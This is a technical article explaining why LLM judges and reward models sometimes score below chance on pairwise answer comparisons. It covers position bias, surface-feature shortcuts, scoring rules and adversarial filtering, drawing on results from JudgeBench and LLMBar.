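# Why model judges sometimes score below chance on pairwise comparisons

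## What a pairwise judge does and what a score below chance means

A judge is a model that reads a request and two answers to it and reports which answer is better. Companies and researchers use judges instead of paying people to compare answers, mostly to evaluate and train chatbots. To check a judge, a researcher runs it on pairs that already have a label recording which answer counts as better. The judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the label. Flipping a coin for every pair would give an accuracy of about 50 per cent.

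Most judges score well above chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges from nine providers on three standard test sets, and the lowest accuracy was 64.5 per cent. But some judges score below 50 per cent on certain other sets. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on pairs designed so that the worse answer looked better. Of the 50 judges, 36 scored below chance, although the same judges had a median accuracy of 89 per cent on easy pairs. A judge that is merely weak should do no worse than chance, so these scores need another explanation.

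### How judges and reward models compare answers

Pairwise judging got its usual form from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They gave a model a question and two answers, and it had to name the better answer or declare a tie. They also had models grade single answers, and tried supplying a reference solution to grade against. Han and Kim (2026) used much the same pairwise method in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They had five commercial models judge 4,000 pairs with a prompt that hides the names of the competing systems, asks for a brief justification, and requires a last line giving the verdict as A, B or tie. A vision-language judge does the same job but also takes images or video as input.

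Han and Kim collected every verdict twice, swapping the order of the two answers, to account for position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because it comes first or second. When Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after a swap only 65 per cent of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8 per cent. Han and Kim's judges were consistent on 78.5 to 89.4 per cent of pairs, but those were ordinary pairs, whose answers differed more, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

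A common remedy for position bias is order averaging, which means judging each pair in both orders and averaging the two results. A judge that always picks the first answer is then right once and wrong once on every pair, so it scores exactly 50 per cent. Position bias alone therefore can't push an order-averaged score below chance, but it can do so in a single-order test if the better answer is always in the position the judge tends not to pick. This is a real risk because RewardBench, a widely used test set, lists the preferred answer first in every pair. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the positions before using it.

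A reward model reaches its verdict by another route. It is a model that developers train on preferences, usually to give one answer a numerical score, and the answer with the higher score wins the comparison. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

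P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of winning, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives 88. Training adjusts the model so that this formula assigns high probability to the labelled winners. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Adding five points to every score would change no verdict, so a score of 7 for a single answer means nothing by itself, and testers look at pairs instead. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, computes pairwise accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer outscores the other one. Because a reward model scores each answer separately, it has no position bias, but it is as prone as any judge to the other kinds of error.

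### Where labels come from and what judges are for

Some labels come from people. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous systems and votes for one. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students. Other labels record which answer is objectively correct. JudgeBench, one of the three sets in Norman and colleagues' comparison, uses this kind of label for questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. A judge can do well against one kind of label and badly against the other. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench.

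Human labels are noisy. Two of the MT-Bench experts agreed on 81 per cent of the pairs on which neither declared a tie, and a single vote from a passing user is probably less reliable. Han and Kim found that three low-cost judges from different companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8 per cent of pairs, compared with the 3.5 per cent expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voters may have picked the worse answer while the judges picked the better one. One vote per pair is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but Han and Kim found some support for noisy votes. When they pooled the votes to compare whole systems, which averages out individual errors, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23.

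Model judges have three main uses. The most familiar is evaluation, where their verdicts are combined into a win rate or a ranking. Arena, the company behind the voting site, trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes and uses it to rank a newly released model in under an hour, before enough people have voted. Judges also label pairs of answers to produce preference data, which developers use to train another model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists this practice as learning from AI feedback. Finally, a judge can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In October 2026 Arena reported post-training image generators this way, with rewards based partly on five million pairwise votes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions a smaller use,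 self-refinement, in which a model evaluates its own output to improve it.

An inverted judge picks the worse answer more often than the better one on a stated kind of pair. In an evaluation, it ranks systems wrongly. It does more harm as a source of training data or rewards, because it pushes the model being trained towards answers that people did not want.

### Why random error stops at chance

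Chance level is the accuracy that random guessing would get under a given scoring rule. It is 50 per cent when the judge must choose A or B, 33 per cent in Zheng and colleagues' tables when a tie counts as a third verdict, and 25 per cent when a reward model must pick the best of four answers. It is also 25 per cent under strict two-order scoring, which shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, if the judge guesses afresh each time. A score of 40 per cent is therefore below chance under the first rule and above chance under the others.

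Some researchers avoid the problem by reporting Cohen's kappa. To calculate it, they subtract the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divide the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Guessing gives zero, perfect agreement gives one, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. In Han and Kim's study, the five judges' kappa against human votes ranged from 0.302 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite down to 0.052 for GPT-6 Luna, which did barely better than guessing on those pairs.

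Now take the ordinary two-way choice, and suppose that a judge would get a share a of the pairs right if nothing disturbed it. Let random error flip a share e of its verdicts, without regard to which answer is better. The accuracy becomes

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.5 + (a − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

With a = 0.8 and e = 0.25, accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 65 per cent. With e = 0.5, the verdicts are coin flips and accuracy is 50 per cent. For any e between zero and a half, the factor (1 − 2e) lies between one and zero, so random error moves accuracy closer to 50 per cent but never past it. Random errors in the labels have the same effect. A judge can score reliably below 50 per cent only if its verdicts are negatively correlated with the labels.

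A judge that reliably scores 30 per cent on a set of comparisons provides as much information about that set's labels as one that scores 70 per cent, because reversing all its verdicts would raise its score to 70. If the better answer comes first half the time, and the judge errs equally often whether it comes first or second, each verdict carries about 0.12 bits of information about the label in both cases, compared with zero at 50 per cent.

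A judge that scores below 50 on one set may score far above 50 on another, where reversing its verdicts would make most of them wrong. One also has to know in advance that the judge will score below chance. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* describes classifiers that scored above chance on their training data and below chance on the test data. Flipping the predictions would have helped, but nobody could have known to flip them until the outcomes were known.

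Repeating the comparison with the same judge and taking a majority vote also doesn't solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on the test set LLMBar. Accuracy was 46.3 per cent with one vote, 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five. It hardly changed because the model tends to repeat its errors on the same pair. If each vote had been an independent draw with a 46.3 per cent chance of being right, a majority of five would have been less accurate than a single vote, at about 43 per cent. A judge can be extremely consistent and still be wrong because of a bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability that Norman and colleagues measured, at 0.992, and also the strongest position bias.

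### A judge that follows a surface feature

A backwards connection does not require a strange judge. An ordinary shortcut will do it, given the wrong set of pairs.

A surface feature is a property of an answer, such as length, formatting or tone, that a judge can assess without checking whether the answer is right. In many datasets the better answer is also longer or tidier, so a judge that goes by appearance often picks correctly. A conflict pair is one in which the surface feature favours the worse answer.

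Let m be the share of conflict pairs in a test set. Suppose the judge follows the surface feature with probability f, and otherwise judges the content, with accuracy c. Following the feature gives the right verdict only on the pairs that are not conflict pairs, so

accuracy = f(1 − m) + (1 − f)c

The formula assumes that the feature favours one of the two answers in every pair, and that the judge falls back on it equally often in both kinds of pair. Real judges are less consistent than this. Suppose a judge has f = 0.7 and c = 0.8. If one pair in ten is a conflict pair, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. If nine in ten are conflict pairs, its accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, although its grasp of content is the same.

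| Share of conflict pairs (m) | Accuracy if f = 0.7 | Accuracy if f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 59% |
| 1 | 24% | 56% |

*Both columns assume that the judge is right on 80 per cent of the pairs it judges by content (c = 0.8).*

On an easy set, the judge that relies more on appearance gets the higher score, so anyone using such a set to choose between the two judges would pick the one that fails when conflict pairs are common. With f = 0.7, accuracy falls below 50 per cent once more than about 63 per cent of the pairs are conflict pairs, while with f = 0.3 it never does. On a set made up entirely of conflict pairs, a judge scores below chance if f is above 0.375, so it can do so even while deciding most pairs on content. Even with perfect judgement of content (c = 1), the judge with f = 0.7 would get only 37 per cent on the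 set with m = 0.9.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded version of the same idea. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model and gives each answer a quality and a surface feature. The judge's preference depends on the sum of the difference in quality, the difference in the surface feature times a bias coefficient, and a constant for position. Ignoring position, the worse answer is more likely to win when the surface term favors it by more than the difference in quality, which happens most easily when the two answers are close in quality. More comparisons don't fix this, because a ranking by wins converges to the order given by quality plus bias. In one test, each answer was a list of true and false statements, with or without empty elaboration, and the task was to find the five best answers out of thirty. A ranking based on Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts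 recovered half of the five on average and did not improve with further comparisons.

Xu and colleagues also prove that raising the quality of every answer in proportion to its surface feature, while lowering the bias coefficient by the same amount, leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether a judge is rewarding substance or polish. That requires outside information, such as trusted labels or the same content written in two styles.

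The value of 0.7 for f is only an illustration, not an estimate for judges in current use. Xu and colleagues found a marked preference for elaboration in several cheap judges and none in the strongest. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench, but they used a single prompt and warn against generalising from it.

### Telling a deficit from bad luck

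A guesser who judges 100 pairs will get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The guesser will get 40 or fewer right about 2.8 per cent of the time, and 30 or fewer about four times in 100,000, so luck occasionally explains a score of 40 but hardly ever one of 30. Low scores are much more common on small sets, and on 20 pairs a guesser scores 40 per cent or lower a quarter of the time. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, cites classifiers that reached 70 per cent on small two-class data sets whose labels held no information. Luck can just as easily produce scores that far below 50 per cent. Qwen3-1.7B's 46.3 per cent could also be luck, since even on 400 pairs a guesser would do that badly about 7 per cent of the time.

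These figures assume independent trials, but the two orders of one pair are not independent. If a judge sees 50 pairs in both orders, always picks the same answer after a swap, and gets 40 of the 100 verdicts right, the second order adds no information and the result is equivalent to 20 out of 50. Random guessing would produce a score that low about 10 per cent of the time, rather than the 2.8 per cent calculated by treating all 100 verdicts as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general correction, a clustered standard error, which widens the margin of error according to how strongly the results within a group are correlated. For one reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, the corrected error was three times the uncorrected one. Repeated runs on the same item need the same correction, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library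 for comparing evaluations.

The more judges a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will score well below chance by luck. If 50 judges each guess at random on 100 pairs, about 23 will score below 50 per cent, and one or two will probably score 40 per cent or lower. The worst score in a long table of judges is therefore weak evidence by itself, and a researcher who singles it out should correct for the number of judges tested.

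Mukherjee and Sitaram's result is stronger evidence. They found 36 of 50 judges below chance, where guessing would give about 23. Mean accuracy over all 50 was 45.6 per cent with both orders averaged, and a second run with a different random seed came within 1.2 percentage points. However, the judges come from only 21 model families and all saw the same pairs, so their results aren't independent, and 36 out of 50 is weaker evidence than 36 tails in 50 coin tosses would be.

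When luck cannot account for a low score, the possible causes are these:

- The scoring rule sets a chance level lower than 50 per cent, and the score is not below chance at all.
- The judge follows a surface feature, and most of the pairs are conflict pairs.
- The judge applies an inverted criterion, a standard that runs opposite to the one in its instructions.
- The judge shares the mistake that the worse answer contains, and so takes the right answer for the wrong one.
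- The labels are wrong, or somebody swapped them while preparing the data.
- The makers of the test set kept the items that chosen models got wrong, which is called adversarial filtering, and the judge resembles those models.

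## Judges on JudgeBench whose verdicts change with the order of the answers

Some judges have scored as low as 13 per cent on JudgeBench. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared the judges' scores with a 50 per cent baseline and concluded that most of those trained specially for judging did much worse than random guessing. But their scoring rule generally requires a judge to pick the correct answer in both orders, and under that rule a guesser can score anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. Most of the low scores come from judges that change their verdict when the answers are swapped, and there is little sign that these judges prefer wrong answers.

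### How the test works

JudgeBench has 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same hard question. The questions come from existing tests and cover college-level knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times, checked the answers automatically, and kept only the questions it got right sometimes but not always. They reasoned that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also be poor at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A second model then rechecked the grading, because the automatic checker had marked some correct answers as wrong due to formatting errors.

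GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so they are similar in style. The correct answers average 562 tokens (words or parts of words) and the incorrect ones 561, so favoring longer answers neither helps nor hurts a judge overall. However, the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself to judge.

Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders. The judge gets a pair right if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. Two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as wrong. Tan and colleagues take contradictory verdicts as a sign that the judge is guessing or cannot tell the answers apart.

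Under this rule, PandaLM scored 13.14 per cent, JudgeLM-7B 25.14 and Prometheus2-7b 34.86. All three are small models fine-tuned for judging, and eight of the ten fine-tuned judges scored below 50. Some general-purpose models also did badly. Claude 3 Haiku scored 33.14, and GPT-4o scored 50.86 when the prompt asked for a verdict without an explanation.

Tan and colleagues give three reasons for the low scores of the fine-tuned judges. PandaLM and JudgeLM can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the researchers often had to cut off the beginning of both answers. Some judges failed to pick a winner. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts, and one version of Prometheus 2 gave more than 200 verdicts such as "10/10" or "Neither A nor B". Many judges also gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. JudgeLM-7B did so on 59.71 per cent of pairs and Prometheus2-7b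 on 52.29 per cent.

A judge that has lost part of the text has less to go on, so its verdicts should get closer to guessing rather than favour the wrong answer. A judge that declares a tie or contradicts itself hasn't settled on either answer, and these results pull the score below 50 only because the scoring rule counts them as errors.

### What guessing earns under each rule

Three hypothetical judges ignore whether an answer is correct. One flips a fair coin for every verdict. Another always picks whichever answer comes first. The third guesses once per pair and keeps the same answer when the order is swapped, as a judge might if it relied on some irrelevant detail of the wording.

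| Judge | One fixed order | Order averaging | Strict two-order scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% to 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Repeats one guess per pair | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Expected scores when the judge must choose A or B. In a single fixed order, the judge that always picks the first answer scores whatever share of the correct answers come first.*

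The strict scores of the first two judges follow from one formula. A judge that picks the first answer with probability q, regardless of content, is right in both orders with probability q(1 − q). This probability is 25 per cent when q is 0.5, 9 per cent when q is 0.9 and zero when q is 1.

A 50 per cent baseline is right for a judge that guesses once and keeps the same answer when the order is swapped, but too high for one that guesses again or chooses by position. GPT-4o's score of 50.86 per cent is about twice what a judge would get by flipping a coin for each order, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better than random guessing.

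With the simple prompt, Mistral-7B, the model from which Prometheus2-7b was made, chose the first answer, A, in 624 of 700 games (a game is one verdict on one ordering) and scored 7.43 per cent. This prompt offers no tie, and the correct answer changes position between the two games, so a judge must choose A in one and B in the other to get a pair right. Mistral-7B chose something other than A in only 76 games, so it could have got at most 76 of the 350 pairs right, or 22 per cent. A judge choosing A at random at the same rate would get about 10 per cent. With a longer prompt that allowed ties, Mistral-7B declared a tie in 618 games and scored 6.57 per cent.

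The same sort of estimate is possible for the fine-tuned judges, because Tan and colleagues report how often each one chose A, chose B or declared a tie. If these shares are a, b and t, a judge that gave the same mix of verdicts at random would get ab + t(a + b) of the pairs right. The second term covers the pairs with one correct verdict and one tie.

| Judge | Actual score | Same mix of verdicts at random |
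|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 13% | 17% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25% | 28% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 27% | 27% |
| Prometheus2-7b | 35% | 19% or 28% |
| AutoJ | 37% | 27% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 25% |

*The right-hand column is calculated from the verdict counts in Tan and colleagues. Prometheus2-7b has two values because a correct verdict paired with an invalid one might count as wrong or as right.*

With 350 pairs, luck alone moves these scores by two or three points, so PandaLM and the two JudgeLM models did about as well as they would have by guessing at random with the same tendencies. The other three did better, but that doesn't prove they can recognise a correct answer, since a judge that guesses and then picks the same answer in both orders would also beat the right-hand column. It is more informative to compare how many pairs a judge gets right in both orders with how many it gets wrong in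 both.

### Pairs on which the judge sticks to its verdict

Prometheus2-7b got 122 of the 350 pairs right (34.86 per cent) and was inconsistent on 183 (52.29 per cent), so it was consistently wrong on at most 45 (12.85 per cent). Of the 167 pairs on which it was consistent, it was right on about 73 per cent. An inverted judge would get more pairs wrong in both orders than right in both. Order averaging, which gives half credit for a contradictory pair, would have scored the same verdicts at about 61 per cent.

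Tan and colleagues do not say how they counted a pair with one valid and one invalid verdict, and Prometheus2-7b gave 73 invalid verdicts. Their "inconsistent" category must include more than opposite choices, because they count about 102 of PandaLM's pairs as inconsistent, and its 159 definite choices could produce at most 79 pairs with opposite choices. If they counted a pair with one correct and one invalid verdict as both right and inconsistent, then Prometheus2-7b's 122 right pairs and 183 inconsistent pairs overlap. Suppose that half of its 73 invalid verdicts fell in such pairs and the rest accompanied wrong verdicts. Prometheus2-7b would then have been right on only about 51 per cent of the pairs it judged consistently, which is close to chance but not below it.

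Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B's results are easier to interpret because it never declared a tie or gave an invalid verdict. It was right in both orders on 53.43 per cent of pairs, wrong in both orders on 27.71 per cent, and changed its verdict with the order on the remaining 18.86 per cent. It was therefore right on 66 per cent of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same, although those pairs are probably easier than the rest.

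Tan and colleagues also found that reward models generally beat judges on JudgeBench. The strict rule affects this comparison because it lowers the scores of judges with position bias, which reward models don't have. Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.29 per cent, nine points above Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, the judge built on the same model. Order averaging would raise the judge's score to 62.9 per cent and eliminate the gap.

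*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for several judges on a 620-pair version of JudgeBench. Llama-3.3-70B had an ordinary accuracy of 63.06 per cent and a strict score, which requires the right verdict in both orders, of 46.94 per cent. Two judges trained for the task, Self-Taught-Eval-70B and CompassJudger2-7B, also had an ordinary accuracy of about 63 per cent and a strict score just under 50. Anyone who saw only the strict scores and assumed a 50 per cent chance level would wrongly conclude that all three judges were worse than guessing.

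Researchers still use both rules. *Judging the Justification* (October 2026) reports JudgeBench results as "positional consistent accuracy", the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. *LegalRewardBench* (October 2026), a test set of legal answers, averages the results from the two orders for judges that generate text.

### Telling position bias from noise

A judge can contradict itself because it follows position or because it is unsure and its choice is unstable. The rate of contradiction sometimes shows which. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, start with a judge that has no position bias. It leans towards one answer because of its content, and picks that answer with probability p in each order, independently. It reverses itself if it picks the favoured answer and then the other one, or the other way round, so

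reversal rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The rate is 18 per cent when p is 0.9 and peaks at 50 per cent when p is 0.5. If p varies from pair to pair, the overall rate is an average of rates that are each at most 50 per cent, so it can't exceed 50 per cent either. Independent noise of this kind can produce a higher rate only by sampling luck.

A judge that favours one position can reverse its verdict more than half the time when the answers are swapped. If it ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q in each order, it names different winners whenever it picks the same position both times. Its reversal rate is therefore q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50 per cent and reaches 100 per cent when the judge always picks the same position.

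Awuni and colleagues applied this test to four open-weight judges, in a study mainly about whether judges favour models from their own family. The judges gave 9,312 verdicts on answers to 194 general requests. They reversed their verdicts on 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order was swapped, and chose the first answer 77.8 per cent of the time. Gemma 2 reversed on 78.8 per cent of pairs, Yi 1.5 on 53.4, Llama 3.1 on 47.3 and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1. A judge that ignored content and chose the first answer about 88 per cent of the time would reverse as often as Gemma 2 did.

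Gemma's result is far too high to be noise. Yi's is less certain, because with 1,164 pairs per judge it is only a little over two standard errors above 50 per cent, and the pairs are not fully independent, since six of them share each request. The rates for Llama and Qwen don't rule out position bias, because a judge that decides partly by content and partly by position can easily stay under 50 per cent.

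For JudgeLM-7B, the verdict counts are better evidence than the same test, because its figure of 59.71 per cent on JudgeBench probably includes pairs with one tie. Every pair appears in both orders, so a judge that went only by content would choose A and B equally often. JudgeLM-7B chose A 399 times and B 229 times, while AutoJ favoured B, choosing it 378 times and A 289 times. JudgeLM-13B was nearly balanced, with 355 verdicts for A and 312 for B, but it was inconsistent on more than half of the pairs, so its problem seems to be instability more than a fixed preference for one position. Tan and colleagues ran the judges without random sampling, so this instability comes from the change in the prompt and not from chance in generating the verdict.

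Averaging a judge's preference over both answer orders cancels a fixed preference for a position, but it can't reveal a preference between the answers if the judge has none. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4-Turbo's averages usually still showed a clear preference for one answer, whereas many of GPT-3.5-Turbo's were near 0.5, the value for no preference. They compared answers from three models at a time, and for more than 96 per cent of instructions GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its verdict with the order on at least one of the three comparisons. Averaging can also hide a real preference. As Awuni and colleagues point out, a judge may prefer one answer but still reverse its verdict because its position bias is stronger, and the pair then counts as a draw. Dropping the reversed pairs can bias the results, because the remaining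 pairs are not a random sample.

### Indecision on search results

The same pattern appears on an easier task. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open-weight models which of two passages better answered a search query, using grades from human assessors as labels. The models had to choose one passage and saw each pair in both orders. They were right in both orders on 50 to 61 per cent of pairs, wrong in both on 4 to 10 per cent, and chose different passages in the two orders on 24 to 45 per cent, which Yu and colleagues count as ties. With the ties removed, the models were right 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Their accuracy looks poor beside a 50 per cent baseline only when the ties are included.

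The judges' main weakness here was that their verdicts changed with the order of the passages. This happened on nearly a third of pairs even when one passage had the top grade and the other was irrelevant. A judge that was inverted on these pairs, preferring the worse passage, would have picked it in both orders much more often. On about three quarters of the pairs where the verdict changed, the model's stated probability for its choice was more than 95 per cent in both orders, so a user who saw only one order would have taken the verdict as firm.

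### Scores on newer models

The best judges now score well on JudgeBench, and their verdicts rarely change when the answers are swapped. In tests from March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues found accuracies of 96.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. They used one verdict per pair and left out ties, so these figures are not directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' results, where the highest was 80.86 for o3-mini. In a separate test that presented each pair in both orders, Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed its verdict on only 2.0 per cent of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.2, so strict scoring would probably lower either model's accuracy by no more than about two points.

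Cheaper judges would score much lower if a pair counted as correct only when the judge chose the better answer in both orders. GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 67.6 per cent and reversed its verdict on 38 per cent of pairs. If it was right on half of those pairs in the order first shown, its strict score would be about 49 per cent, close to the 50.00 that Tan and colleagues measured with a different prompt. The same estimate for Qwen 3 8B gives a strict score of about 46 per cent, compared with an accuracy of 64.5. Several judges also reversed much more often on JudgeBench than on ordinary chatbot answers. Llama 3.3 70B reversed on 7.7 per cent of pairs on MT-Bench and 25.3 per cent on JudgeBench, presumably because position matters more when the judge can't separate the answers by content.

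Judges in other studies are still sensitive to order. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 judges on programming tasks and found all of them sensitive to changes such as swapping the answers. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge that generates text changed its verdict on 21.9 per cent of items when the answers were swapped, compared with 0.2 per cent for a reward model. The paper also tested CLM, a judge that compares numerical representations of the texts and scores each answer separately. CLM changed its verdict on only 0.02 per cent of items but still scored only 47.5 per cent on JudgeBench. Position bias cannot explain that score, but it could be due to chance, since the confidence interval of 42.6 to 51.8 per cent includes 50 per cent.

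## Judges on LLMBar that prefer the more polished wrong answer

Most of the low scores on JudgeBench come from judges that change their verdict when the answers swap places. On LLMBar, a 2023 test set, several judges instead chose the wrong answer in both orders. LLaMA-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was wrong in both orders on about 55 per cent of the adversarial pairs and right in both on about 20 per cent, so reversing its verdicts would have made it more accurate on those pairs. Large judges from 2026 get about 90 per cent of LLMBar pairs right, but some very small ones still score below 50 per cent.

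### The pairs in LLMBar

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed LLMBar so that its labels would not depend on taste. In each of its 419 pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing collections of human preferences. The researchers rewrote or discarded any pair without an objectively better answer, such as one where the instruction asked for a yes-or-no question and the two answers were a question about lunch and a question about a meeting.

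In the other 319 pairs, called adversarial, the wrong answer tends to look better. There are four kinds:

- **Neighbor** (134 pairs): the wrong answer is a reply to a similar but different instruction.
- **GPTInst** (92 pairs): GPT-4 writes the similar instruction, and ChatGPT (at that time GPT-3.5 Turbo) replies to it.
- **GPTOut** (47 pairs): GPT-4 replies to the original instruction, with orders to seem correct but be unhelpful.
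- **Manual** (46 pairs): the researchers wrote the pair themselves.

Zeng and colleagues made the Neighbor pairs as follows:

1. They took an instruction from a public training set.
2. They searched the same set for the most similar other instruction, skipping near-duplicates, since one answer could be right for both.
3. A weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, answered the original instruction.
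4. For the wrong answer, they took the training set's own reply to the other instruction. A stronger model or a person had written it, so it was usually more polished.
5. ChatGPT compared the two as answers to the original instruction, using four prompts and both orders. If most of the eight verdicts were right, the researchers dropped the pair.
6. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected or discarded the faulty ones.

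In one pair, the question is the surface area of a cube with side 4. The right answer is just "96". The wrong answer was generated for a different question, how to calculate the surface area of any cube. It gives the formula 6s² with a muddled explanation and never works out the number. LLaMA-7B originally answered 144, and the researchers changed this to 96 after the pair had passed the filter. So when ChatGPT judged this pair, it was choosing between a wrong number and an unfinished answer, and preferring the formula was not clearly a mistake.

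People find the adversarial pairs easy. Two team members who had not helped select the pairs judged a sample of 60 and agreed with each other on 57 (95%).

### Scores in 2023

Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose one answer. Zeng and colleagues reported the accuracy averaged over the two orders and the share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. From these two figures we can calculate how often a judge was right in both orders and how often it was wrong in both. A pair on which the verdict changed with the order counts as half correct, so the share right in both orders equals the accuracy minus half the share of such pairs.

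| Judge | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0% | 32.6% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| ChatGPT, with rules | 81.5% | 30.6% | 11% | 50% | 39% |
| Falcon-180B, with rules and step-by-step reasoning | 57.0% | 50.4% | 6% | 5% | 89% |

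*The last three columns are for adversarial pairs and are calculated from the accuracy and consistency in Zeng and colleagues. Adversarial figures are averages of the four subsets.*

ChatGPT, prompted with rules that tell the judge to put following the instruction first, scored 81.5 per cent on natural pairs and 30.6 per cent on adversarial ones. LLaMA-2-70B did about as badly on the adversarial pairs, with 32.6 per cent, and gave the same verdict in both orders on 75.3 per cent of them. It did worst on Neighbor, where it was right in both orders on about 17 of the 134 pairs and wrong in both on about 100, errors that position bias can't explain.

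Falcon-180B, another open-weight model, is an example of position bias. When it reasoned step by step, its adversarial accuracy was 50.4 per cent, but it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 11.5 per cent of pairs. It was right on about half of those pairs, so there is no sign that it preferred the wrong answer.

Zeng and colleagues also tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit for training on preferences, and both scored below chance on Neighbor. The one trained on language models' preferences scored 68.0 per cent on natural pairs but 17.9 per cent on Neighbor, or 24 of 134 pairs. Random guessing would get 67 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The reward model trained on human preferences scored 38.1 per cent on Neighbor.

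Judges did not score this low on every kind of adversarial pair. On GPTOut, LLaMA-2-70B scored 55.3 per cent, and the reward model that scored so badly on Neighbor reached 59.6 per cent. With only 47 pairs, both results are compatible with guessing. In GPTOut, both answers respond to the same instruction, whereas in Neighbor and GPTInst, the wrong answer responds competently to a different one. The judges may therefore have rewarded a good reply without checking closely what the user had asked, which is slightly different from preferring polish. Zeng and colleagues did not vary polish and relevance separately, so we can't determine from their scores how much each contributed.

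### Whether the filter produced the result

One can fairly object that the researchers built ChatGPT's own low score into the test, because they dropped a candidate pair when most of ChatGPT's verdicts on it were right. Suppose a judge gets 80 per cent of the pairs right and always repeats its verdicts. If we keep only the pairs it got wrong and test it again, it will score zero, even though it has no general preference for wrong answers.

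Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect on language-understanding tests. They used one model at a time to remove the easy questions, then scored 18 models on the rest. Filtering with a strong model lowered every model's score, but it did so more for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter, and nearly all of these fell several places in the ranking. Phang and colleagues also looked at ANLI, a test whose later rounds use questions people wrote to fool a model called RoBERTa-large. In those rounds, RoBERTa-large scored well below chance, while most other models scored about at chance. They advise against using the filtering model to measure how hard a test is.

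Whatever misled ChatGPT on LLMBar also misled many other models. If the filter had collected only mistakes peculiar to ChatGPT, we would expect ChatGPT to score far below chance and the other judges to be unaffected. But LLaMA-2-70B and the two reward models, which had no part in the filtering, scored between 31 and 38 per cent. SteamSHP, a small model trained to choose between two answers, scored 31.1 per cent and was wrong in both orders on about 63 per cent of adversarial pairs. The 36 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram found below chance were also judging LLMBar pairs, and their internals are covered in a later section.

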